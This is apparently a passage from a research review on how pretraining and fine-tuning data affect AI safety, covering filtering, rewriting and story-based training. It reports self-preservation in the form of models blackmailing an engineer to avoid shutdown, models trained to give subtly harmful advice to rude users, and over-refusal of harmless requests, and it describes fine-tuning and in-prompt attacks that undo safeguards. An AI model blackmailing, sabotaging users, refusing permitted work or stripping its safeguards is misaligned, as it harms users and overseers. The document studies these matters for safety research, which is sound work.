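In the second case, the model with aligned examples became slightly worse than its base version. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because their post-training data taught models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests and had little to do with deception or the pursuit of power.

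Better post-training might therefore close much of the gap. Olmo 2, a public model with 7 billion parameters, scored 7.7% on the matched questions under the same prompt, and the comparable version of Olmo 3, from the same developers, scored 13.3%. Neither was trained on the added documents. Both are more capable models with different training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it shows that a model can have a low rate on this test without special pretraining documents.

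In the table, the model that saw misaligned examples throughout pretraining had an unexpectedly low rate after post-training, 21% compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. In the 4chan experiment, models that had seen more abuse in pretraining were similarly easier to correct, and Tice and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation. But the same kind of documents made the finished model worse when they came late, with rates of about 42%.

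If the 4chan explanation is right, early exposure gives a model a clearer representation of bad conduct, which post-training can then suppress, while late exposure mainly strengthens the behavior. Nobody has tested this directly, and the low rate comes from a single pretraining run. Strangely, that run's misalignment rate fell sharply in midtraining, even though the model was still being trained on misaligned examples.

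Aligned examples slightly lowered average scores on seven standard tests of ability, from 49% for the unfiltered model to 45% when the examples appeared throughout training and 47% when they were added late. The biggest drops were in basic science questions (from 85% to 74%) and everyday physical reasoning (from 66% to 55%). The moral content of the examples probably didn't cause the decline, because misaligned examples throughout training also lowered the average, to 46%. Adding any large block of artificial text may lower scores, or the scores may vary from run to run.

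A much smaller experiment raises doubts about how long such lessons last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked helpful AI systems with concern for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. But the first model was trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the format alone may not explain the gap.

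According to the paper's abstract, this advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, but according to its list of contributions, the improvement survives fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues used far more documents, even in their late versions. That may explain why their effect lasted, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Stories about people

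The experiments so far used text about AI systems, which a model could have applied to itself fairly directly. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that stories with only human characters can also change how an assistant behaves, at least when a developer fine-tunes a model on stories written for that purpose.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice on an everyday matter such as a trip or a household project. In most of them, both people are polite and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper stays calm but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The narration doesn't comment on what the characters do, so these stories depict sabotage without endorsing it.

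Another model then played a user in conversations on new subjects, such as an insulin dose or a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping. After fine-tuning on polite stories alone, the assistant gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9% of conversations. When the training data included 100 sabotage stories (1.7% of the total), it did so in 16%. It never did so when the user stayed polite, so it had learned to give harmful advice only in response to rudeness.

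Some of these cases may not be sabotage, since the assistant might simply be giving in to an angry user who seems to dislike cautious advice. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one scenario, the user mentions an eight-month-old son, then insults the assistant's writing style and asks whether to stir mashed banana or honey into the boy's oatmeal. Honey can cause botulism in infants.

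On this test, the GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never chose the unsafe option, while the one trained on 2,000 chose it in 8.4% to 64.4% of cases, depending on the scenario. Kimi K2.6, trained in the same way, chose it in 3.2% to 21.5% of cases after 100 sabotage stories. For GPT-4.1, the evidence that fewer than 2% of the stories are enough is therefore weaker than the first test suggests.

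Another experiment is a clearer example of out-of-context learning. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on stories in which a helper always gives good advice about spreadsheets. In one version, the narration hints that the helper dislikes spreadsheets, for instance by describing fingers that pause over the keys. When asked whether it would rather do a spreadsheet task or give someone emotional support, the model chose the spreadsheet 43% of the time after stories with neutral narration, 16% after hints of dislike and 66% after hints of enjoyment.

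No character had stated such a preference, and the researchers had removed stories in which the narrator named one. The model inferred an attitude from body language and then expressed it as its own choice. After training on the stories that hinted at enjoyment, it also became more likely to prefer logic puzzles to recommending comforting books or films, though none of the stories included that choice.

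### Which character the assistant takes after

A novel usually contains both good and bad people, so it matters whose behaviour a model adopts. To find out, the researchers gave two kinds of character different harmless quirks. The helper is kind and useful in 4,000 stories and dismissive in another 4,000. In half of each set, someone tells the helper not to do something, and the kind helpers respond by talking about bees, the dismissive ones by talking about crows. An assistant is very unlikely to start talking about bees for any other reason, so the quirk shows which characters influenced it. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

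After fine-tuning, Kimi K2.6 showed the kind helper's quirk in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive helper's in about 10%. When the second character instead politely asked for help, the gap was smaller, with about 30% for the helper's quirk and 20% for the other character's. When a system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive character's quirk. The model had learned both quirks, and which one it showed depended on the role it was playing.

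This fits the formula above, with training changing what each kind of character does. It fits less well with Marks and colleagues' account of fine-tuning, in which the data is evidence about which existing character the assistant is. A story about two people gives no such evidence, and a helpful adviser who talks about bees when told "don't" is unlikely to be a character the model learned in pretraining.

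The best-controlled test compared universities. The researchers wrote 7,216 stories with a blank for the name of the helper's university and filled in the name last. Some helpers had a mug or sweatshirt from an elite university such as Stanford or MIT, and others had one from a less selective university such as Middle Tennessee State. The two groups differed systematically only in that name. GPT-4.1 picked up the elite group's quirk in 49.6% of conversations and the other group's quirk in 21.7%.

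Opinions transferred as well. In another set of stories, the characters argued about whether to prioritise future generations or people alive today. GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 54.8% of its free answers when the elite characters held that view, and in 21.1% when they held the opposite view. When universities were assigned to characters at random, the rate was 27.5%.

A second measure, in which the model chose between charities, was harder to interpret because fine-tuning on the randomly assigned stories alone raised how often the model chose the future-focused charity from 16.3% to 69.2%. The stories therefore had a large effect unrelated to universities.

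The researchers don't know why the university matters. The assistant may just resemble graduates of such universities because it is a technical expert on many subjects. They doubt that the source's prestige explains the effect, because an earlier study found that a source's credibility had little influence on which claims models adopted from artificial documents.

If the pattern holds in ordinary training, a story about a courteous, knowledgeable adviser who betrays a client could affect an assistant more than one about a foul-mouthed thug, though a toxicity filter would be more likely to remove the story about the thug. But the evidence comes from concentrated fine-tuning on very artificial stories, in which university merchandise appears five to eight times. Simple quirks persisted when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data, but in a base model, mixing the stories with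 text like pretraining data made the transfer much weaker.

### Science fiction and Claude

Anthropic has publicly blamed fiction for the behaviour of its own models. In 2025, it reported that models from several companies, including its Claude 4 family, sometimes used blackmail in invented scenarios. In a typical case, the model reads in company emails that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it threatens to reveal the affair.

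Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model acting on its own with email or other tools. They argue that in the unfamiliar situation, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI systems from its pretraining. They write that these "most likely" came from science fiction.

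Anthropic was less cautious in a public statement. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company attributed the behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That phrase covers more than science fiction and leaves out the gap in safety training.

Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence for their view. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it was relying less on the character from its safety training. They also trained a base model further on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the rate of misconduct still fell significantly after the same fine-tuning.

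A larger experiment combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In tests on smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

Tice and colleagues found that fiction reduced misalignment far less than documents about specific dilemmas did. They tried 5,219 older stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was an artificial token. The rewritten stories were much less effective even though they totaled 881 million tokens. Much of a novel is plot and scenery, so even one with a loyal AI character may teach a small model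 little about what to do when someone wants to shut it down.

The Anthropic stories describe the AI's reasons and feelings in detail, and many are about difficult conversations with users, which is closer to an assistant's work. Explaining reasons also helped in Anthropic's fine-tuning experiments. Examples in which the model merely declined to misbehave lowered the misconduct rate from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. These differences between the stories may explain the disagreement over fiction, but the two teams also used different models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of their stories were necessary.

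Their experiments show that good stories can improve a model's behaviour. They don't establish that bad stories caused the blackmail, because good examples might help a model just as much if it had no expectations about AI. To test that, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without science fiction about dangerous AI, keep everything else the same, and see whether it still blackmailed. The filtered model from Tice and colleagues comes closest, but the filtering also removed news, safety research and technical writing about AI, and the model was too weak for a test as complicated as the blackmail scenario.

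## What does removing harmful text achieve?

The effect of removing harmful text depends on what the text teaches. Removing most of the text about a technical subject can leave a model largely ignorant of it, with little loss of other abilities, and this ignorance is harder to undo than safeguards added after pretraining. Removing examples of a tendency, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, can also change a model, but that change seems easier to reverse.

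### Removing a scientific subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could stop a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. As a stand-in for dangerous information, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, and varied only the filtering.

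Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the corpus without further checks. A small neural network classifier then scores the rest, and the researchers discard those above a threshold. The classifier stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

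The researchers used two versions of the filter. The "strong" version used only the word list and removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The "weak" version was the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it also used the classifier and removed only 5.0% of documents. Both versions removed many harmless documents because the researchers preferred removing too much to missing harmful text. They repeated some of the remaining text when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

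The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the unfiltered model and the one with the weak filter.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered subject (chance is 25%) | 43.6 | 33.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 51.9 | 54.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation | 55.2 | 55.8 |

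The filter removed just over half of the model's margin above chance on the target subject, while the other scores barely fell or rose. The first row covers only 868 of the WMDP-Bio questions. On the full set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question text. They also tried a format in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options, and there the filtered models scored at chance.

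A filtered model might also score badly because it has seen fewer multiple-choice questions on scientific subjects. To check this, the researchers trained both models on about 99,000 extra questions from other fields. Both gained about two points on the target subject, so the gap remained.

### Retraining and information in the prompt

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can fine-tune the refusals away. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered subject. After 10,000 training steps, the models had improved on that subject but were still worse than the original unfiltered model.

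Circuit breaking is a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activations when it processes a chosen subject. When applied to the unfiltered model, it worked about as well as filtering at first, but a little fine-tuning on the subject restored the knowledge. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid much of the protection, though the same fine-tuning didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject at all.

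The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't much data. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the project, claims only "tamper-resistance" in its shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*, because it expects enough high-quality data to overcome the filtering.

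Missing information also may not fully explain the slow recovery. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the speed of fine-tuning also depends on how a model's parameters are arranged. According to the paper, rearranging some of the unfiltered model's parameters, without changing its outputs, can make it recover more slowly than the filtered one. Slow recovery under one attack therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, though the filtered models' low scores before the attack are separate evidence that they lack it.

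Filtering does little to stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another model, each based on a biology paper's abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstracts were in the prompt. They had learned to read scientific text from the rest of the corpus, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had removed.

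Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A person who can find the right document could also read it without a model, which limits the extra danger. The filtered models' ability to use supplied text may even be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing information.

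The researchers also tried replacing the filtered knowledge with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite papers on the subject with incorrect facts, then added these false papers to midtraining. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the filtered subject. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough about the subject's vocabulary to guess well on the tests.

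### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The models were "medium" size, which the post doesn't define.

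Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin above chance. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The results for mathematics were noisier.

The experiment supports the finding that developers can remove some knowledge of a subject without much damage elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about how much they can remove, because even the unfiltered model did poorly on the test. Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds and highlighted one that balanced safety and usefulness well, which may make the result look slightly better than it would on new tests. They didn't fine-tune the filtered model to see whether the knowledge would come back.

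The researchers compared classifiers on artificial test documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when they used Claude to double-check the smaller model's decisions on real pretraining data, the resulting filter unexpectedly caused a slight increase in harmful knowledge. The researchers suggest that the artificial documents were too unlike real web pages for the scores to predict filtering performance well. They used the smaller model alone.

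### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Harmful information may take up only a few sentences of a document. A filter that works on whole documents must then either delete the harmless text too or keep the harmful sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) labels individual tokens instead. One of the texts used to train its classifier is an article about growing vegetables in water. The article mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence, so a token filter could remove that sentence and keep the farming advice.

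Their models were too small to show truly dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology and other subjects. They tested two versions of the method. In the first, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. If m_t is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other, training minimises the sum over all positions t of

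−m_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

The second version, called removal, also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model can't use it as context either. This breaks up sentences but hides more of the information.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data with between 3% and 50% of tokens filtered out. When both methods reduced the ability to predict medical text by the same amount, token filtering did less damage to the ability to predict biology text.

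They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much filtering reduced compute efficiency. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one 7,000th of the compute. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the compute.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than the direction of the effect. Training data increased in line with model size, so the largest model should have needed roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest. The 7,000-fold figure therefore seems to rely on extending the trend to unfiltered models smaller than any in that range. But the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew steadily with size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models.

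Tests of medical knowledge also showed a large effect. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Asked a common health question, one token-filtered model began its answer, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Claude Sonnet 4 judged far fewer of the token-filtered models' answers to such questions to be correct, though the paper gives the reduction as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.

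Developers still need accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting them at scale the critical challenge for filtering, and proposes concentrating unwanted knowledge in particular parameters that developers can later remove. Rathi and Radford found that adding a few random errors to their labels made filtering much less effective. Developers can partly make up for a poor classifier by removing more tokens and training a larger model, but in Rathi and Radford's tests this also reduced performance on subjects the researchers wanted to keep.

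### How much retraining restores the knowledge?

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model by disrupting its internal representations. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model filtered by token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to reach that level as one treated with RMU.

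In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) independently repeated this kind of test and added their own method. They first filtered out medical documents. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. It shows how much each model's loss on exam-style questions differs from an unfiltered model's, and a higher number means less knowledge. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does.

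| Method | Medical loss | Biology loss | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Undoing token filtering took 2.2 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, and undoing suppression during pretraining took about 20 times as much. Suppression also did less damage to the model's performance in biology than token filtering. But all these amounts of fine-tuning are tiny compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens the model saw in pretraining. For scale, 0.23 million tokens is about as much text as two novels.

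This seems hard to reconcile with O'Brien and colleagues' models, which still lagged after 305 million tokens. One likely reason is that a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common terms, while answering factual questions requires particular facts. The studies also differ in subject, model size and filter. How durable filtering appears therefore depends heavily on what counts as recovery.

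### Are propensities different?

Filtering looks less effective in studies of harmful behaviour than in studies of scientific knowledge. Maini and colleagues, and Li and colleagues in the 4chan experiment, found that models pretrained on less harmful text could be more vulnerable to some attacks after safety measures were applied. They suggested that a model needs to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this is true of a model's behavioural tendencies but not of precise knowledge.

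They argue that the effect of filtering depends on how much information a task requires. A model can state the correct dose of a rare drug only if it has learned a fact that may appear in just a few documents, and a filter can remove most of them. It needs only common words and a general idea of hostility to insult someone, and it can comply with a harmful request by doing what it does with thousands of harmless ones. No filter can remove all the text that makes insults and harmful compliance possible without removing most of the corpus.

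They tested the idea on two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They also made variants with added defences such as circuit breaking. They then tried to make all the models comply with harmful requests, either by fine-tuning them on examples of compliance or by putting such examples in the prompt. GPT-4o graded the answers to 250 new requests.

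On average, the filtered variants were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, but much more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. This fits the hypothesis and suggests that filtering for general harmfulness gives little protection against a determined user. O'Brien and colleagues caution that the models are small and may not represent much larger ones.

The test can't show that the difference between knowledge and propensities caused the result. The biology models were four times as large, had no chat training and were trained on text from a different filter, aimed at one subject. Maini and colleagues' filter may simply have been less accurate, as Minder and colleagues' check of their safety classifier suggests. GPT-4o also graded the answers on whether they were correct and specific, so its grades partly measured knowledge. A better test would filter the same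 corpus in two ways, once for a subject and once for a propensity, and train otherwise identical models on the two versions.

Filtering does affect propensities. In the earlier experiments, it greatly reduced toxic output from base models, and removing text about AI lowered the misalignment rate that Tice and colleagues measured. The hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about whether the improvement survives attempts to undo it.

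In their review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that filtering builds durable safeguards when it removes whole fields of science or engineering, but not when it targets toxicity or compliance. This isn't independent support, since Casper and O'Brien also led the biology experiment. They also say that filtering works less well for niche scientific topics, which complicates the hypothesis because a niche topic is precise knowledge too. Perhaps a model trained on the surrounding field can infer or quickly relearn the missing part.

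### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

If a model has never read about a danger, it might fail to recognise a dangerous request. Rathi and Radford tested this objection to filtering by training their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then giving them new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. Document filtering worked badly because that model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about, but whether it does depends on how developers removed the subject from its training data.

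Rathi and Radford think that the model trained with token removal learns to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Medical terms stand out because the model was rarely trained on them. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because an abusive message consists mostly of words that are also common in harmless text. Their result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that filtering toxic text makes models worse at detecting it.

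If this explanation is right, a filtered model should be able to recognise medicine in general but struggle to tell one branch from another. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations tested this prediction. They separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but in filtered models they were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but it would be harder to make it refuse only some.

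That is a serious limitation when users need help with the subject. An assistant should explain why a partner's demand to track someone's phone is controlling, and refuse to help the partner do it. Refusing to discuss controlling relationships would leave the people who most need advice without it. The medical experiment addresses the objection for subjects a developer wants to exclude entirely, but not for harms a model has to recognise in context.

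Filtering can also remove information that the public has a right to know. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments or companies could misuse alignment methods for censorship, notes that keyword filters can suppress particular facts or historical events, while trained classifiers can suppress whole viewpoints. Someone who filters or manipulates a public dataset could also influence every model that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing.

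### What developers report in 2026

Large developers still describe their filtering mostly in general terms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* says that the model's training text, more than 10 trillion tokens, was "curated and filtered for quality and safety". In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI partly credits changes to the composition of the pretraining data for making Astra better aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI also changed later stages of training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

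Anthropic likewise says on its Transparency Hub that it used several cleaning and filtering methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* is a little more specific. The developers removed or redacted personal data as well as sexual content, and they plan to add filters for individual harms in future training.

According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models with the same weapons-related filters it had used for GPT-4o. But Casper and colleagues cite later tests by Wallace and colleagues that found the filtering ineffective. They add that missing details about the filtering make it hard to tell why one filter succeeds and another fails.

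Models may also develop some abilities without much text about them. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's skill at cyberattack and defence tasks probably comes from its general abilities, not from targeted training. If so, removing only text about hacking might weaken that skill less than removing text about a scientific subject weakens knowledge of its facts, because ordinary programming text would still teach much of what the model needs.

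## Is rewriting harmful text better than removing it?

In the most direct comparison so far, rewriting harmful text worked better than removing it. A small model trained on safe and rewritten text complied with fewer harmful requests than one trained only on the safest text. But rewriting can lose facts, and most of that project's overall improvement came from other additions, such as examples of refusals. A later project kept the original documents and inserted short moral comments, which improved the model's choices in ethical dilemmas, but only when post-training used answers in the same style.

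### How Safety Pretraining treats each document

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and artificial textbooks. They gave each document a harm score from 0 to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' ratings to miss as little harmful text as possible. On test documents that GPT-4o-mini had labelled, this method caught 95% of those scoring at least 1 and 75% of those scoring at least 3.

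| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children | Kept |
| 1 | Mild swearing, casual references to alcohol | Rewritten |
| 2 | Minor insults, brief mentions of politics or religion, amateur medical advice | Rewritten |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, brief mentions of crime or self-harm | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of self-harm | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |
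| 5 | Threats, hate speech, instructions for crimes, graphic sexual content involving crimes | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

The scale mostly measures how sensitive a subject is, not whether the writer approves of it. A newspaper article that briefly mentions a suicide could score 3 and be rewritten.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a conversation or a similar format, usually for children of about 11 to 14. It was prompted to keep the main ideas, explain why they were sensitive and make every sentence safe when read alone. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.

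For pages scored 4 or 5, a model wrote a dialogue in which one person asks for something harmful from the original page and the other politely refuses and explains why. Llama then rewrote these dialogues as articles that teach the same moral lesson.

### What the lynching postcard gained and lost

The page about the Duluth postcard had a short caption and website text about signing in and leaving comments. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground, and postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the United States. In the rewritten version, a child asks about a picture of "some people hanging from trees". The parent calls lynching a painful part of the country's history and connects it with racism.

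The conversation adds this judgement and drops the useless website text. But the portion that Maini and colleagues print also omits the place, the year, the number of victims and the fact that they were Black. The parent speaks only of "people who are different from us". The souvenirs are missing too, although they are strong evidence that many people at the time treated such killings as something to celebrate. The conversation mentions trees but the caption doesn't, so Llama seems to have made up that detail.

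Maini and colleagues found that their early rewriting prompts often produced text that skipped important details. They got better results after telling the model not to eliminate any ideas. They improved the prompts by reading examples and asking GPT-4o what was missing, but they don't report how many names, dates or other facts the rewrites kept.

They also warn that training only on the safest text risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but their own tests show little sign of this. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model trained on unfiltered text scored 35.2%, the one trained only on text rated 0 scored 34.6%, and the one that also had rewritten text scored 33.0%. The models' averages over nine tests, in the same order, were 42.8%, 42.7% and 43.5%. These tests cover general knowledge and reasoning, so they could easily miss a loss of knowledge about lynching or sexual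 violence.

### The effect of each addition

Maini and colleagues trained a series of models, adding one component at a time to measure the effect of each treatment. They post-trained all the models on data that included examples of refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured the attack success rate on standard collections of harmful requests.

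The researchers chose this point because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They describe all the models' rates before the mathematics training as near zero. But they also say the standard models' rate nearly quadrupled after it, so if it reached 38.8%, it must have started at about 10%.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8 |
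| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Score 0 and rewritten text | 33.6 |
| Previous mixture and refusals | 25.1 |
| Previous mixture and moral lessons | 20.0 |
| Previous mixture and harm tags, with tag-guided decoding | About 8 |

Adding rewritten text lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with the safest text alone, and by 5.2 points compared with unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues say that the moral lessons brought the largest gain, but in their figures the refusals lowered the rate more, by 8.5 points compared with 5.1 for the lessons. They added each component on top of the earlier ones, so a different order might give different results.

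The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% is evidence against one extreme form of filtering. Maini and colleagues see it as a sign that models need some exposure to unsafe text. But their filter removed even pages with mild swearing or a passing reference to politics. A filter that removed only the worst documents might not have this effect. The researchers also appear to have trained only one model on each mixture, so some of the five-point difference could be chance.

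The safety-pretrained models did better even before post-training. When the researchers turned harmful requests into the beginnings of documents, the standard base model completed 44% of them harmfully, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model. Maini and colleagues report the same overall fall, measured after post-training, from 38.8% to 8.4% in the abstract of the version they published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

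### How tag-guided decoding works

For the last step in the table, Maini and colleagues inserted a special token at random positions in harmful passages, with the number of insertions equal to 5% of the passage's length. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. The model learned to predict this token when reading or writing harmful text, and the researchers used those predictions to choose safer answers.

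Their method, Safe Beam Search, is based on beam search, which builds several possible answers at once and keeps the k most probable. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It extends each partial answer y with several likely next tokens t.
2. It calculates the probability of each extended answer y′, using log p(y′) = log p(y) + log p(t | y).
3. It uses the model to calculate the probability that the harm tag would come immediately after y′.
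4. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
5. It keeps the k most probable answers from the remaining half and repeats the process.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that k is 2 and there are six candidates:

| Candidate | Probability of answer | Probability of harm tag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | Discarded as risky |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 | Kept |
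| C | 0.12 | 0.15 | Discarded as risky |
| D | 0.08 | 0.02 | Kept |
| E | 0.05 | 0.10 | Discarded as risky |
| F | 0.02 | 0.01 | Discarded as improbable |

Ordinary beam search would keep A and B. Safe Beam Search keeps B and D.

The program always discards half of the candidates, so it has to keep some even if all of them are harmful, and it may discard the best answer even if all of them are harmless. It also needs an extra prediction for every candidate, which slows down text generation. A developer can use the method on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the model can switch back to ordinary decoding.

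The fall from 20.0% to about 8% combines the effects of a change in the training data and a safeguard that operates while the model writes, so it doesn't measure how much the tags alone changed the model's tendencies.

Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during fine-tuning, which left the rate at about 30%. They conclude that tags need to be present from pretraining. However, the model they fine-tuned had standard pretraining, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. Those additions lowered the rate to 20.0% without any tags, so they could account for much of the gap between 30% and 8%.

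### Does the model refuse too much?

A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. Maini and colleagues checked for this with 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects and found no loss of helpfulness, but in their paper's introduction they mention a modest increase in unnecessary refusals.

Minder and colleagues tested the finished model, SafeLM, on two other collections of harmless requests, and it refused 33.2% of them. Their own small models refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. When they replaced SafeLM's post-training with their own, its refusal rate fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. The original post-training therefore seems to have caused much of the excessive refusal and some of the resistance to attacks.

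### Keeping the document and adding a comment

Rewriting destroys the original text unless the developer also keeps a copy. Minder and colleagues instead left documents intact and inserted short first-person reflections. They call the method Synthetic Persona Pretraining because it is meant to teach the model one well-defined character from the start and later make that character the assistant.

They used 500 billion tokens from the Olmo 3 pretraining data. They added reflections to every document that Maini and colleagues' classifier had rated 3 or higher, and to randomly chosen harmless documents with the same total length. These two groups made up about 10% of the documents in the corpus. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text, but writing them took about twice as much GPU time as training the largest model once.

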